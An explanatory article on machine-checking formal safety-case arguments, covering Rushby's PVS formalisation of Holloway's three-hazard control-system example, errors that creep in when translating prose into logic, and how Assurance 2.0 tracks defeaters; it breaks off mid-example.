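# Machine checking of formal safety arguments and the work left to human assessors

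## Safety arguments and what it means to make one formal

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear licensees, railway signalling suppliers, operators of offshore oil platforms and makers of infusion pumps write safety cases, and in several of these industries the system cannot go into service until a regulator has accepted the case. "Assurance case" is the broader term for similar arguments about any critical property, such as security or availability. Some computer scientists have proposed writing parts of these arguments in formal logic so that software can check the reasoning, leaving people free to assess the facts.

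### What a safety case contains and who judges it

A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false. One example in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* is "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". The top claim is the conclusion that the developers want readers to accept, and subclaims support it. Evidence includes test results, hazard analyses, review records and data from the system's use. The argument connects evidence to claims in steps. Each step goes from subclaims or evidence to the claim they support, which can then serve as a subclaim one level up. A premise is anything the argument takes as given, such as a test result, an assumption about the operating environment or the rule that certain subclaims suffice for a claim.

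A full case also contains much besides argument. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK professional network, lists the rest: the system's boundary, the criteria for acceptable performance, known deficiencies, assumptions about how people will use the system, and a history of design decisions.

The explicit argument is the newer part of a safety case. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) contrasts safety cases with older guidelines such as DO-178C, which covers software on commercial aircraft. DO-178C lists the objectives a developer must meet, 71 of them for the most critical software, but does not explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence but has to justify the choice.

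After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable accidents in the industry had fallen by more than 75 per cent, though a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes. British nuclear engineers had already added an explicit argument to their safety cases in the late 1970s, when they were considering a reactor with a computer-based shutdown system and had no good way to cover computers in the existing kind of case. But prose arguments proved hard to review. Researchers who studied industrial safety cases in the 1990s reported having to annotate and cross-reference every one before they could find the argument.

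Diagrams were introduced to solve this problem. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) is the reference for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents claims, evidence and context as shapes and links them to show what supports what. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the company Adelard developed, is similar but uses different shapes and gives more room to the written justification of each step.

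The developer of the system usually writes the case, or else the operator responsible for its safety does. An assessor then reviews it and either decides whether to accept it or advises on that decision. Assessors may work for a regulator, a certification body or an auditor, and their power can be considerable. According to regulators' texts quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, nobody in Australia may build, operate or decommission an offshore facility without a safety case in force, and in Great Britain the Health and Safety Executive must accept a gas transporter's case before the company conveys gas.

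In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) writes that an assessor must decide whether the claims are appropriate, the evidence is valid and the argument is correct. Only the correctness of the argument is a question of logic. Assessors can get any of these wrong. An experienced practitioner told Rushby he feared that regimes without a strong safety culture would accept almost any safety case after a show of diligence over minor details. The official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 found massive fault with a major safety case.

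### Three meanings of "formal"

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon distinguishes three things people may mean when they call an argument formal: it has a fixed syntax, it uses symbols instead of ordinary words, or it is deductive rather than inductive. An argument can have one of these properties without the others.

GSN and CAE each have a fixed syntax, meaning rules for which elements of an argument may connect to which, and a program can check a diagram against those rules. But the boxes in the diagram hold ordinary sentences, which the rules barely constrain, so a well-formed diagram can still contain a false claim.

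Symbols go further, into the sentences themselves. Graydon's example is a rule about aircraft engines: the thrust reversers stay inhibited while the aircraft is off the ground. In logical notation this becomes something like `NOT on_ground IMPLIES NOT reversers_enabled`. A computer can now manipulate the sentence, though somebody must first write down in English what `on_ground` stands for. (All wheels bearing weight, or one?)

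Deduction concerns the strength of the link between premises and conclusion. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In an inductive step they make it likely, and new evidence may still overturn it. Mathematical induction, a method of strict proof, is unrelated despite the name. Graydon shows the difference with an argument that appears, in some wording, in most safety cases:

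- The hazard identification was adequate.
- The system manages all the identified hazards acceptably.
- Therefore the system manages all hazards acceptably.

This step is inductive. A competent team can follow a good procedure and still miss a hazard, and an accident involving that hazard would refute the conclusion even though both premises are true. Changing the first line to "The team identified all the hazards" makes the step deductive, although it is still in plain English. If that line is true and the system manages every hazard the team identified, then the system manages every hazard.

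For Graydon the change merely relocates an induction that nobody can avoid. The doubt has moved out of the step and into its first premise, since all the team can offer in support of "all the hazards" is a record of workshops and checklists. Rushby, writing in 2015, wants exactly that relocation. Suppose, he argues, that some subclaims only suggest a claim:

`p1 AND p2 AND ... AND pn SUGGESTS c`

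Then there ought to be some further condition *a* that would turn the suggestion into an implication, perhaps after adjustments to the other subclaims:

`a AND p1 AND p2 AND ... AND pn IMPLIES c`

If nobody can imagine such a condition, the step is a fallacy. If the developers know anything about *a*, they ought to add it to the argument, and if they know nothing about it, they cannot estimate how doubtful the step is. Rushby concludes that every step from subclaims to a claim should be deductive. Uncertainty would then remain only in the steps from evidence to a claim, where assessors can weigh it. He calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

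Both versions of the argument leave the same total doubt about the hazards. The rewording seems useful because it lets the assessor demand justification for one plainly stated premise. However, that premise is stronger than anything a hazard workshop can establish.

Safety cases have many readers besides the assessor, including engineers who modify the design, operators who change procedures and safety staff who monitor the system in service. Graydon warns that formal logic limits the audience to people who can read it. A deductive step written in plain English avoids this problem, but a theorem prover (a program that derives conclusions from formal premises or checks such derivations) cannot process it. Machine checking of the reasoning therefore requires symbols as well as deduction, and somebody has to keep the symbolic version readable or maintain a prose version beside it.

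### Validity, soundness and consistency

Logicians have exact words for the ways in which an argument can be in order. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Rushby gives an example that fails the test:

- All men are mortal.
- Socrates is a man.
- Therefore Socrates is dead.

The argument is invalid, even though all three lines are true today, because both premises were true while Socrates was alive and the conclusion was false. Replacing "dead" with "mortal" makes it valid, because if every *p* is a *q*, and *a* is a *p*, then *a* is a *q*, whatever the letters stand for. Since validity doesn't depend on what the terms mean, a computer can check it.

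Soundness asks for more. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The following argument is valid but unsound:

- All men are blue-eyed.
- Socrates is a man.
- Therefore Socrates is blue-eyed.

Here a general rule is false, which in a safety case would correspond to a bad rule for getting from subclaims to a claim. A particular fact can be false instead, as in Rushby's variant: all men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal. That would correspond to a faulty item of evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group has a subtler case, which repeats the familiar argument about Socrates word for word, except that "Socrates" is a cat with the philosopher's name. The argument is still valid, but one premise is now false, and only someone who knows that Socrates is a cat can tell.

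Consistency is a property of a set of statements, namely that they can all be true together. Rushby's example starts from a reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" and objects to the premise that all men are mortal. Add his objection to the argument and the premises include these:

- All men are mortal.
- James Brown is a man.
- James Brown is not mortal.

Any two of these lines can be true together, but not all three. This contradiction is worse than a single false premise because, in classical logic, contradictory premises prove anything. The first two lines imply "James Brown is mortal". It follows that either James Brown is mortal or the reactor is safe, since an "either-or" statement is true when one half of it is. But the third line rules out the first half, which leaves "the reactor is safe". Every step is valid, so a prover that checked only validity would accept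 the argument. Consistency therefore has to be checked separately. Even consistent premises can be false, as with those about blue-eyed men.

Safety writers sometimes use these words more loosely. The standard for UK military contractors, as Graydon quotes it, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case, where "valid" plainly covers more than logical form. In his 2010 paper, Rushby proposes tools to check the "logical soundness" of a case, meaning what his 2015 report calls validity.

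### Rushby's proposal

The proposal began from the size of real safety cases. In 2010, Rushby asked how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice if a sound case were altered slightly so that it was no longer sound. He describes the arguments as large but simple, which makes them tiring for people to check but well suited to a theorem prover. He proposed that developers write in logic the parts of the argument that lend themselves to it and have a prover check them automatically. Experts, whose time is scarce, could then review the parts that need their judgment: estimates of probability, appeals to experience, and lists that may be incomplete, such as the list of hazards. He tried the idea on the top level of a small published case for a control system, and the prover checked it in seconds.

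*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) distinguishes two sources of doubt about a safety case. Logic doubt is doubt about the reasoning, given what people know about the system. Epistemic doubt is doubt about that knowledge, which covers the requirements, the environment, the design and the hazards. Rushby holds that there is no third source, and points to the traditional division of engineering checks into verification (did we build the system right?) and validation (did we build the right system?). He argues that calculation can largely eliminate logic doubt, in the spirit of Leibniz, who imagined philosophers settling disputes by calculation. It cannot do the same for epistemic doubt, because a team cannot use rules of inference to identify a hazard it forgot.

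Rushby illustrates the difference with the ontological argument, a classic proof of the existence of God, which he had checked with a theorem prover. The proof is formally correct, but few readers will think it settles whether God exists. Most will want to examine the premises and how the conclusion was formalised. Rushby expects assessors of a formalised safety case to do the same. The argument they assess would rest on formal models and on claims accepted on an expert's judgment, each with the expert's written justification attached. Assessors could still test the logic, for instance by deleting an assumption and seeing where the proof fails.

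Rushby himself places the worst problems on the epistemic side. He wrote in 2013 that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft originated in imperfect system-level requirements or in mismatches between those and the software requirements. If he is right, relieving assessors of logic-checking directly removes few causes of accidents, and the benefit has to come from how they use the time saved. Rushby also hoped to make assessors' questions easier by recording knowledge of the world as simple constraints. For example, people can judge a stated maximum stopping distance for a car more easily than the equations of a full braking simulation.

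Rushby presents all of this as a hypothesis. In 2010 he wrote that whether checking the logic is worthwhile depends on whether faulty reasoning is a significant hazard to real safety cases, and he did not know if it was. His evidence was indirect. Theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had been sure were sound, but those arguments came from formal verification, where they are proofs about designs and algorithms. In the 2013 paper he goes further and argues that evaluating large cases *requires* automated help, yet he calls its proposals "deliberately speculative". Graydon notes that Rushby offers no empirical evidence for either the benefit or the need.

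Even with a working prover, the division of labour would be worthwhile only if logical errors were common enough in real cases to justify the effort of formalisation, and if the hours saved went into examining premises rather than writing and maintaining the formal version. Assessors would also have to be able to judge premises apart from the reasoning that uses them, which Graydon doubts. In 2010, Rushby ranked experiments on whether formalisation brings any benefit as the most important task for the future, and three years later he still advised researchers to "try this out and see if it works".

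## Turning a written argument into logic that a prover can check

The small case that Rushby formalised in 2010 comes from a paper about writing safety arguments without diagrams. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, sets out one argument in five textual styles, from ordinary prose to a two-column layout like a school geometry proof. The argument concerns an unnamed control system with three hazards, which Holloway labels H1, H2 and H3 and does not describe. In outline it runs as follows:

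- The control system is acceptably safe because its developers have eliminated or mitigated all the identified hazards and have built the software to suitable integrity levels. (An integrity level is a grade for the rigour of software development.)
- Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that the developers have eliminated H1.
- H2 would be catastrophic. A fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it, puts the probability of H2 below one in a million a year, the limit for catastrophic hazards.
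- H3 would be a major hazard. Its fault tree puts the probability below one in a thousand a year, the limit for major hazards.
- Development records show that the primary protection system reached the required integrity level 4 and the secondary protection system the required level 2.

### Four statements and the rule that joins them

Rushby began by splitting the opening sentence into four statements:

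- The safety claim is appropriate for this system in this context.
- A certain set contains all the hazards relevant to the claim.
- The system handles every hazard in that set.
- Together, these facts are enough to make the system safe in its context.

Rushby's term "handles" covers both elimination and mitigation. He also moved the software's integrity level under mitigation, whereas in Holloway's version it was a separate branch of the argument.

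The statement about the claim becomes `appropriate(claim, system, ctx)`, where `ctx` is short for the context of use. `appropriate` is a predicate, meaning a property or relation that either holds or fails for the things named in the brackets. For the hazards Rushby uses a function, `allhazards(claim, system, ctx)`, whose value is the set of all hazards, and he calls that set `hset`. "The system handles every hazard in the set" becomes `FORALL h IN hset: handles(system, h)`, and the conclusion is `safe(claim, system, ctx)`. An axiom, a formula that the prover takes as given, joins the parts:

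```
appropriate(claim, system, ctx)
AND FORALL h IN hset: handles(system, h)
IMPLIES safe(claim, system, ctx)
```

The axiom means that if the claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard, the system is safe. Many safety cases use this form of argument. Replacing the particular claim, system and context with variables would turn the axiom into a general rule, which engineers could review once and use in many cases. Rushby reports that Adelard had identified eight such patterns, but he did not know whether all of them could be formalised effectively.

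The prover has no access to what these symbols mean. It can use only what the axioms state about them and the fact that different names stand for different things. Logicians call such symbols uninterpreted. Number symbols and `<=` are exceptions, because the rules of arithmetic are built into the prover. If somebody renamed `safe` to `purple` throughout the file, the prover would find the same proof. Anything that follows from the axioms still holds for real systems and hazards, provided the axioms are true of them.

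Rushby represents the set of hazards with a single symbol, `allhazards`. The logic doesn't show how the hazards were found, and the justification for the symbol's value is a written account of human judgement. He rejected the alternative of having the logic range over every potential hazard and pick out the real ones, because it implies that there is an objective list of potential hazards to filter.

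### How a reviewer's approval becomes an axiom

None of these formulas establishes that the claim is appropriate. That depends on legislation, precedent and experience, which somebody has to write up. Rushby gives the resulting document a name, `approp_claim_doc`, and adds a rule:

`good_doc(approp_claim_doc) IMPLIES appropriate(claim, system, ctx)`

`good_doc` is another uninterpreted predicate. Reviewers who have read the document and find it adequate add `good_doc(approp_claim_doc)` as an axiom, and the prover then derives that the claim is appropriate. Rushby admits that the deduction is trivial, but it is useful as a record that the document exists, which statement it supports, and that someone has judged it good enough. Different versions of the predicate could distinguish the developers' approval from the reviewers'. Rushby also suggests attaching the document itself to its name, so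 that a modified prover could collect all the documents that support a conclusion.

The list of hazards enters in the same way:

`good_doc(hazard_doc) IMPLIES allhazards(claim, system, ctx) = {: H1, H2, H3 :}`

Reviewers who approve `hazard_doc` accept that H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards. They must either add the axiom or leave it out, even if they think the hazard analysis is only fairly thorough. If they add it, the proof does not record their doubts.

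### Discharging hazard H2

To show that the system handles H2, Rushby needs a rule about mitigation. For any system `s` and hazard `h`, his two rules combine into this one:

```
fta(s, h) <= max_prob(severity(h))
AND integrity(s, h) >= sil(severity(h))
IMPLIES handles(s, h)
```

Here `fta` is the probability from the fault tree analysis, and `max_prob` is the highest probability allowed for a hazard of a given severity. `integrity` is the level to which the developers built the software, and `sil` is the lowest level allowed. The prover can then reason as follows:

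1. Reviewers have approved `hazard_doc`, so H2 is catastrophic.
2. For catastrophic hazards, the axioms set a maximum probability of 1/1000000 and a minimum integrity level of 5.
3. Reviewers have approved the fault tree document for H2, so its probability is at most 1/1000000.
4. Reviewers have approved the integrity document for H2, so the software's integrity level is 5.
5. The probability is within the limit and the integrity level is high enough, so the system handles H2.

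Similar reasoning shows that the system handles H3, and the approved formal verification shows that it handles H1. The approved list contains no other hazards, so the system handles every hazard on it, and `safe(claim, system, ctx)` follows.

The prover does not check the contents of the fault tree. If an analyst left out a common power supply and the true probability is a hundred times higher than calculated, a reviewer has to notice the error before approving the document. In this version, the lower-level evidence appears only as named documents, but Rushby points out that parts of it could be formalised, for example by linking the claim about H1 to a model of the design.

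### What the prover returns

The prover that checked the case in seconds was PVS, a verification system from the research institute SRI International, where Rushby worked. He writes that a user can type the formulas into it almost verbatim. PVS also lists the axioms that the proof actually used. For a fuller version of the case, the list contained:

- the rule about handling every hazard, and the rules for eliminating and mitigating a hazard;
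- the axioms that assign a maximum probability and a minimum integrity level to each severity;
- the approvals of the documents on the appropriateness of the claim, the hazards and their severity, the elimination of H1, the probabilities of H2 and H3, and the integrity level of the software.

The assessor needs to review the items on this list. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to find fault with one of them, with the meaning attached to the symbols, or with PVS. Test results that do not support any item on the list play no part in this proof. They may be unnecessary, or the developers may have forgotten to connect them to the argument.

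The rules on the list deserve as much attention as the documents. The mitigation rule, for instance, treats integrity level 5 as enough for software that guards against a catastrophe, but Rushby notes elsewhere in the 2010 paper that nobody has clearly justified a correspondence between integrity levels and probabilities of failure. PVS applies the rule without checking it because the rule is an axiom. An assessor who traced the proof only to the approved documents would miss one of its most debatable premises.

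*PVS Survival Tips*, a user guide, distinguishes "complete" proofs from "incomplete" ones, which are finished but depend on lemmas that nobody has yet proved. A report that PVS has proved the system safe is therefore of little use until the assessor knows which kind of proof it is.

### Withdrawing an approval

A reviewer can test the argument by changing it. Suppose she finds that the fault tree for H2 uses failure rates from the wrong type of valve. She deletes the axiom `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)` and runs the proof again. PVS can no longer derive that the probability of H2 is at most one in a million, so it cannot derive that the system handles H2, and the proof of safety fails. PVS can still prove the claims about H1 and H3, so she knows that the problem is confined to one hazard.

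A failed proof means only that safety no longer follows from the remaining axioms, and the system may still be safe. Some tools can produce a counterexample, a situation in which all the remaining axioms are true and the conclusion is false. Here, H2 might have a probability of one half in the counterexample, which no axiom now rules out.

Withdrawing the approval of `hazard_doc` has a much wider effect. PVS loses both the list of hazards and the severity of H2, because both depend on that document. A reviewer who accepts the list but disputes the severity has no way to record this, which is a weakness in how Rushby divided the evidence. Rushby later recommended breaking large expert justifications into smaller pieces connected by explicit reasoning. Reviewers could then specify their doubts more precisely, but there would be more formulas to write and check.

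Rushby also uses these experiments to answer those proponents of safety cases who follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Toulmin emphasised justification over inference and made room in an argument for qualifications and rebuttals. Rushby thinks this suits subjects such as aesthetics or morality, where reasonable people may go on disagreeing. Safety cases concern a designed object and agreed evidence, so he expects reasonable people to accept the conclusion if the argument is sound. He also argues that Toulmin, writing in the 1950s, had only the printed page, on which an author has to anticipate every objection. A prover lets readers try out their own objections, which helps those who can operate it.

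### Which logic, and why the proofs are easy

Rushby wanted a logic that could express safety arguments and that software could handle automatically. He thought developers were unlikely to adopt formalisation without such automation. His example needs "for all" statements, uninterpreted symbols, sets and arithmetic. First-order logic with set theory covers these, but it is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every question written in it.

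Safety arguments do not need the full power of first-order logic. Once reviewers have approved a list of three hazards, "the system handles every hazard" means "the system handles H1, and it handles H2, and it handles H3". The general rule about mitigating a hazard `h` becomes a statement about H2 alone when `h` is replaced by H2. The resulting formulas contain no "for all", and programs can always reach an answer for such formulas with uninterpreted symbols and equality.

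SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers do this work. An SMT solver determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, given built-in theories such as arithmetic. To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a user adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises. If the solver shows that these statements cannot all be true together, the conclusion follows.

The H2 example needs only simple theories. For uninterpreted functions, the main rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Since `severity(H2)` equals `catastrophic`, the solver can derive that `max_prob(severity(H2))` equals `max_prob(catastrophic)`, which is 1/1000000. It then uses arithmetic to compare this number with the fault tree's figure. Some solvers can also return an "unsat core", a smaller set of formulas that already conflict. If the denial of the conclusion is in that set, the other formulas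 in it are premises sufficient for the proof.

Each step in such a proof is short and needs no mathematical ingenuity, which is why Rushby calls safety arguments large but simple. In 2010, SMT solvers could often solve problems with hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints in seconds, and PVS already used one called Yices. A prover could therefore plausibly handle the logic of a full safety case, but Holloway's example is far too small to demonstrate this. The solvers' speed also doesn't indicate how long people would take to write thousands of formulas correctly.

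### Keeping the formal case readable

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) returned to Holloway's example and proposed ways to make a formal case easier to understand and challenge.

PVS users can introduce a premise with either `AXIOM` or `POSTULATE`, which PVS treats as synonyms. Rushby proposes using `POSTULATE` for premises that rest on evidence, such as "H2 is catastrophic", and `AXIOM` for rules of reasoning, such as "a system is safe if it handles each of its hazards". The choice doesn't affect the proof, but it lets a reader see whether to ask for a document or for a justification of the rule.

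Rushby also proposes a way to switch each premise on or off using a defeater, which is a recorded doubt or objection aimed at a particular part of an argument. He adds a defeater `d` to a premise `p` by rewriting the premise as `NOT d => p`, where `=>` means "implies". The prover can use the premise while `d` is false. If a reviewer sets `d` to true, the prover can no longer use the premise, and the reviewer can see which conclusions no longer follow. Nobody has to delete anything, and the objection stays visible in the file.

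Rushby illustrates the switches with an imagined exchange between reviewers and developers. The reviewers worry that H2 and H3 may not be independent, since both protection systems might fail on the same occasion. The developers add a fourth hazard, H23, for H2 and H3 occurring together, and a rule that a system which handles each of them separately also handles H23. PVS then proves the system safe. The reviewers doubt the new rule and switch on its defeater, and the proof fails.

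The developers then offer different evidence, that a similar system has already been used in a similar setting, and the proof succeeds again. But the reviewers are not sure that the settings are similar enough, so they switch on the defeater for this evidence too, and the proof fails. Finally the developers argue that the two lines of support, though each is flawed, are sufficient together. The reviewers agree and replace their two switches with a single condition, that the defeaters are not both true, and PVS then proves the system safe.

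The exchange clearly records who doubted what. However, the last condition asserts that at least one line of support is good, and two doubtful arguments don't guarantee that. Both could fail if a hidden dependence between the protection systems undermined the rule about H23 and a difference in operating conditions made the earlier system irrelevant. A double failure would be less likely if the flaws were independent, but still possible. PVS cannot check whether the condition is true, because the reviewers have entered it as an axiom.

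Switching premises on and off can also leave axioms that contradict one another, so Rushby wants software to check for contradictions whenever the settings change.

### Where the translation can go wrong

In slides for a 2013 talk, Rushby asked both "Did I truly prove the theorems?" and "Did I prove the right theorems?" A prover can check the proof, but whether the theorem is the right one depends partly on the translation from English. In *Proofs and Assurance*, a summer school lecture, Rushby (2016) reminded students that formal methods show only that one string of symbols entails another, and asked how confident anyone can be in the link from those symbols to the world.

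Holloway's example, published in its original prose and in two formal versions, shows how easily formalizing an argument can change its claim. Holloway's sentence is about all *identified* hazards, whereas Rushby's formulas are about all hazards, with a separate premise that the identified ones are complete. An assessor could therefore accept the sentence without accepting the formulas. Rushby made this change openly, and it makes the step deductive, as the rewording does in Graydon's hazard example. Yet Holloway writes in the same paper as his example that safety arguments are "rarely, if ever, deductive", and he avoids the word "prove" even in his version modelled on geometry.

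Other changes are harder to spot. Holloway assigns integrity levels 4 and 2 to the primary and secondary protection systems. Rushby's 2010 version gives the software integrity level 5 with respect to H2, a figure that is not in Holloway's text. The 2013 version restores levels 4 and 2 but ties them to H2 and H3, although Holloway never specifies which protection system guards against which hazard. Rushby noticed this gap as soon as he began to formalise the argument, and he counts the discovery as a benefit of formalisation. It is a benefit, but he then had to guess what a fuller argument would contain. His 2013 rule also uses only H2's severity and the integrity level to derive that the system handles H2. The rule no longer includes the fault tree, so the proof would still hold if the fault tree were withdrawn.

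Punctuation can change a formula completely. The axiom that Rushby printed in 2010, shown near the start of this section, has no brackets around the "for all" part. According to the *PVS Language Reference*, `FORALL` binds more loosely than `AND` or `IMPLIES`, so it takes in everything to its right. Under that rule the axiom would have this structure:

```
appropriate(claim, system, ctx)
AND (FORALL h IN hset:
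       (handles(system, h) IMPLIES safe(claim, system, ctx)))
```

Without the brackets, the formula would assert that the claim is appropriate, with no approval needed, and that handling any one hazard is enough to make the system safe. Rushby plainly didn't mean this. He was printing a sketch, the file he ran may well have had the brackets, and his 2013 version does. But a prover would accept either formula, and with the faulty one it would "prove" safety from the elimination of H1 alone.

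An alert assessor could catch this mistake from the prover's output. The list of axioms might contain no approvals for H2 or H3, which would be odd in an argument about three hazards. If the assessor withdrew the approval of H2's fault tree, the proof would also still succeed when it should fail. What-if checks therefore test the translation as well as the evidence, if the person running them decides beforehand which approvals should matter.

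Some errors arise from conventions of logic that ordinary readers do not expect. In classical first-order logic, giving something a name assumes that it exists. Rushby (2013), in *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, describes a dispute about this. Oppenheimer and Zalta used a prover to study the medieval proof of God's existence and believed they had found a simpler version. Garbacz replied that the simplification came from introducing a name for God, which assumed the existence that the dropped premises had served to establish. A safety engineer who wrote `backup_pump` into a formula could make the same mistake about a pump that nobody has installed. The prover PVS guards against some cases by requiring the user to prove that a description such as "the greatest being" fits exactly one thing, but it cannot check whether the pump is actually in the plant.

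The English can also contain errors that readers correct without noticing. Holloway writes that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where he evidently meant "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". A literal translation would be true of any system, because every identified hazard has been identified. Rushby's formulas follow the intended meaning. A translator has to make such corrections, but each one is a judgement that the assessor should be able to see.

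The prover cannot detect that a unit has been left out of a formula. Holloway's limit for H2 is one in a million *per year*, but Rushby's formula contains only the number 1/1000000. If the analyst who drew the fault tree worked in failures per hour, a result of one in a million would satisfy the formula, although it corresponds to nearly 1 per cent a year, almost 9,000 times the limit. The list of axioms would look right, and the proof would still fail, as it should, when a reviewer withdrew the fault tree's approval. To find the error, somebody has to compare the fault tree's units with those in Holloway's sentence.

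## Checking the structure of an argument and tracking open objections

Turning Holloway's sentences into formulas introduced errors. One way to avoid such errors is to leave the claims in English and have software check only how they fit together. Rushby and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard proposed this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method of the same name. The method also requires developers to look for and record objections to their own argument. A team led by the engineering company Honeywell built a prototype tool for the method, Clarissa/ASCE, on top of Adelard's editor for safety cases.

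Clarissa/ASCE treats a claim such as "The system handles H2" as an indivisible unit and stores only the links between claims. It cannot detect that the sentence mentions a hazard, or that "H2 is under control" means much the same.

That is enough because the developers do the difficult reasoning elsewhere. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat a mathematical proof about a design as a calculation for a separate tool. The safety case cites the result as evidence for a plain claim, such as "The design eliminates H1".

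### Five kinds of step

Developers using Assurance 2.0 can build an argument from only five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise. "The control system is acceptably safe" might become "The control system keeps every hazard within its agreed probability limit".
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing or property with a claim about another. "The design eliminates H1" might support "The installed software eliminates H1".
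- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, for example by hazard, by component or by period of time.
- **Calculation** works out a figure in one claim from figures in others, such as a system's failure rate from those of its components.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects an item of evidence to a claim.

Evidence usually enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about what the evidence is, such as "The fault tree analysis puts H2 below one in a million a year". The second, usually a substitution, supports a claim about what the evidence means, such as "H2 has a probability below one in a million a year". If the analyst left out a common power supply, the second claim may be false even though the first is true. Separating the two claims shows an assessor where to look for that mistake.

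Most steps also have a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step holds. For a decomposition by hazard, the side-claim is that the developers have identified all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. In logical form, a step is:

`side-claim IMPLIES (subclaims IMPLY parent claim)`

This is equivalent to:

`(side-claim AND subclaim 1 AND ... AND subclaim n) IMPLIES parent claim`

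Logically, then, a side-claim is another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate so that developers have to justify it explicitly. The side-claim states the condition Rushby asked for in 2015, under which the subclaims imply the parent claim rather than only suggest it. Developers also write a prose justification for each step, explaining why the parent claim follows.

### Why validity becomes a check on a graph

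Each step counts as a premise of the form "if these claims are true, so is that one". If all the steps are correct and all the claims at the bottom are true, the top claim follows by going up the links one at a time. A program can therefore establish validity by checking the shape of the argument:

- Every part connects to the rest, and there is a single top claim.
- No claim supports itself through a loop.
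- Every branch ends in evidence or a declared assumption. It may also end in a reference to a completed argument elsewhere, or in a doubt that the developers have formally accepted.

The check finds unfinished branches and stray pieces of argument. The drawing tool prevents another common fault, in which one step ends in a slightly different claim from the one the next step needs. Both steps share one node on the diagram, so the wording cannot differ. However, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) points out that the lower step may still justify only a weaker claim than the one written in the node. It classes this as unsoundness, which the check cannot detect.

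The check does not test whether each step is reasonable. It would pass a step from "The control panel is blue" to "The system handles H2", because the argument takes that step as a premise.

Omissions can also pass the structural check. If the developers delete the whole branch about H3, the argument is still valid, because it is connected, has one top claim and ends in evidence. In Rushby's formal version, PVS would catch the deletion because the approved list of hazards still contains H3. Assurance 2.0 keeps the claims in English, which avoids translation errors but leaves the assessor to notice that the side-claim no longer matches the subclaims.

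### Three values and the rules for objections

In Clarissa/ASCE, a defeater is a red oval containing a claim, such as "The justification for this step is inadequate". It can point at any node. If it points at a claim or another defeater, it affects that node, but if it points at evidence or a step, it affects the claim that the evidence or step supports.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the argument does not settle the matter. Leaving defeaters aside, the values spread upwards by these rules:

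- A declared assumption is true. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim about what the evidence is counts as true if the evidence is present, and as unsupported if it is missing.
- A claim about what the evidence means is true if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is weak, and false if the evidence strongly contradicts it. People make this judgement, and the rule also requires the claims beneath to be true.
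- A claim that rests on an argument elsewhere takes the value which that argument gives it, or is unsupported if there is none yet.
- For any other step, the parent claim is true if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true. Otherwise it is unsupported.

The last rule means that a false subclaim makes its parent unsupported, not false. Suppose an argument infers "The system handles H1" from "The design eliminates H1", but the design doesn't eliminate H1. The system may still handle H1 by making it sufficiently rare. Concluding that it doesn't would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "if not A, then not B" from "if A, then B". The inference would be legitimate if the subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim, but the tool doesn't interpret the English, so it can't detect these cases.

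An ordinary defeater affects a claim in one of three ways:

| State of the defeater | Its value | Effect on the claim it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | False | The claim keeps the value it would have without the defeater |
| Uninvestigated | Unsupported | The claim becomes unsupported |
| Sustained | True | The claim becomes unsupported |

An uninvestigated or sustained defeater overrides any amount of support for the claim. The claim can still be true even when a defeater is sustained. For example, the fault tree for H2 could contain an error even though the true probability is within the limit.

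Since both kinds of defeater leave the claim unsupported, a reader has to look at the defeater's own value to see what to do next. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate the objection. If it is true, the developers need to change the argument and possibly the system.

Other methods treat objections less strictly. In *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in safety cases, a defeater reduces confidence by degrees. GSN has a notation for challenges, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that its standard leaves experts to judge how a challenge affects the rest of the argument. The all-or-nothing rule in Assurance 2.0 prevents developers from outweighing an objection with more evidence on other points, but it also means that a trivial doubt blocks the top claim as completely as a fatal one until somebody deals with it.

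### An objection to the control system

The control-system argument makes a small tree. To keep it short, this version leaves out the claims about what each item of evidence is:

```
The control system is acceptably safe.
  Side-claim: H1, H2 and H3 are the only hazards,
              alone or in combination.   [hazard analysis]
  The system handles H1.                 [formal verification]
  The system handles H2.                 [fault tree, integrity records]
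  The system handles H3.                 [fault tree, integrity records]
```

At first every claim is true. Then a reviewer suspects that one power failure could disable both protection systems, a combination the hazard analysis may have missed. She attaches defeater D1, "The two protection systems share a power supply," to the side-claim.

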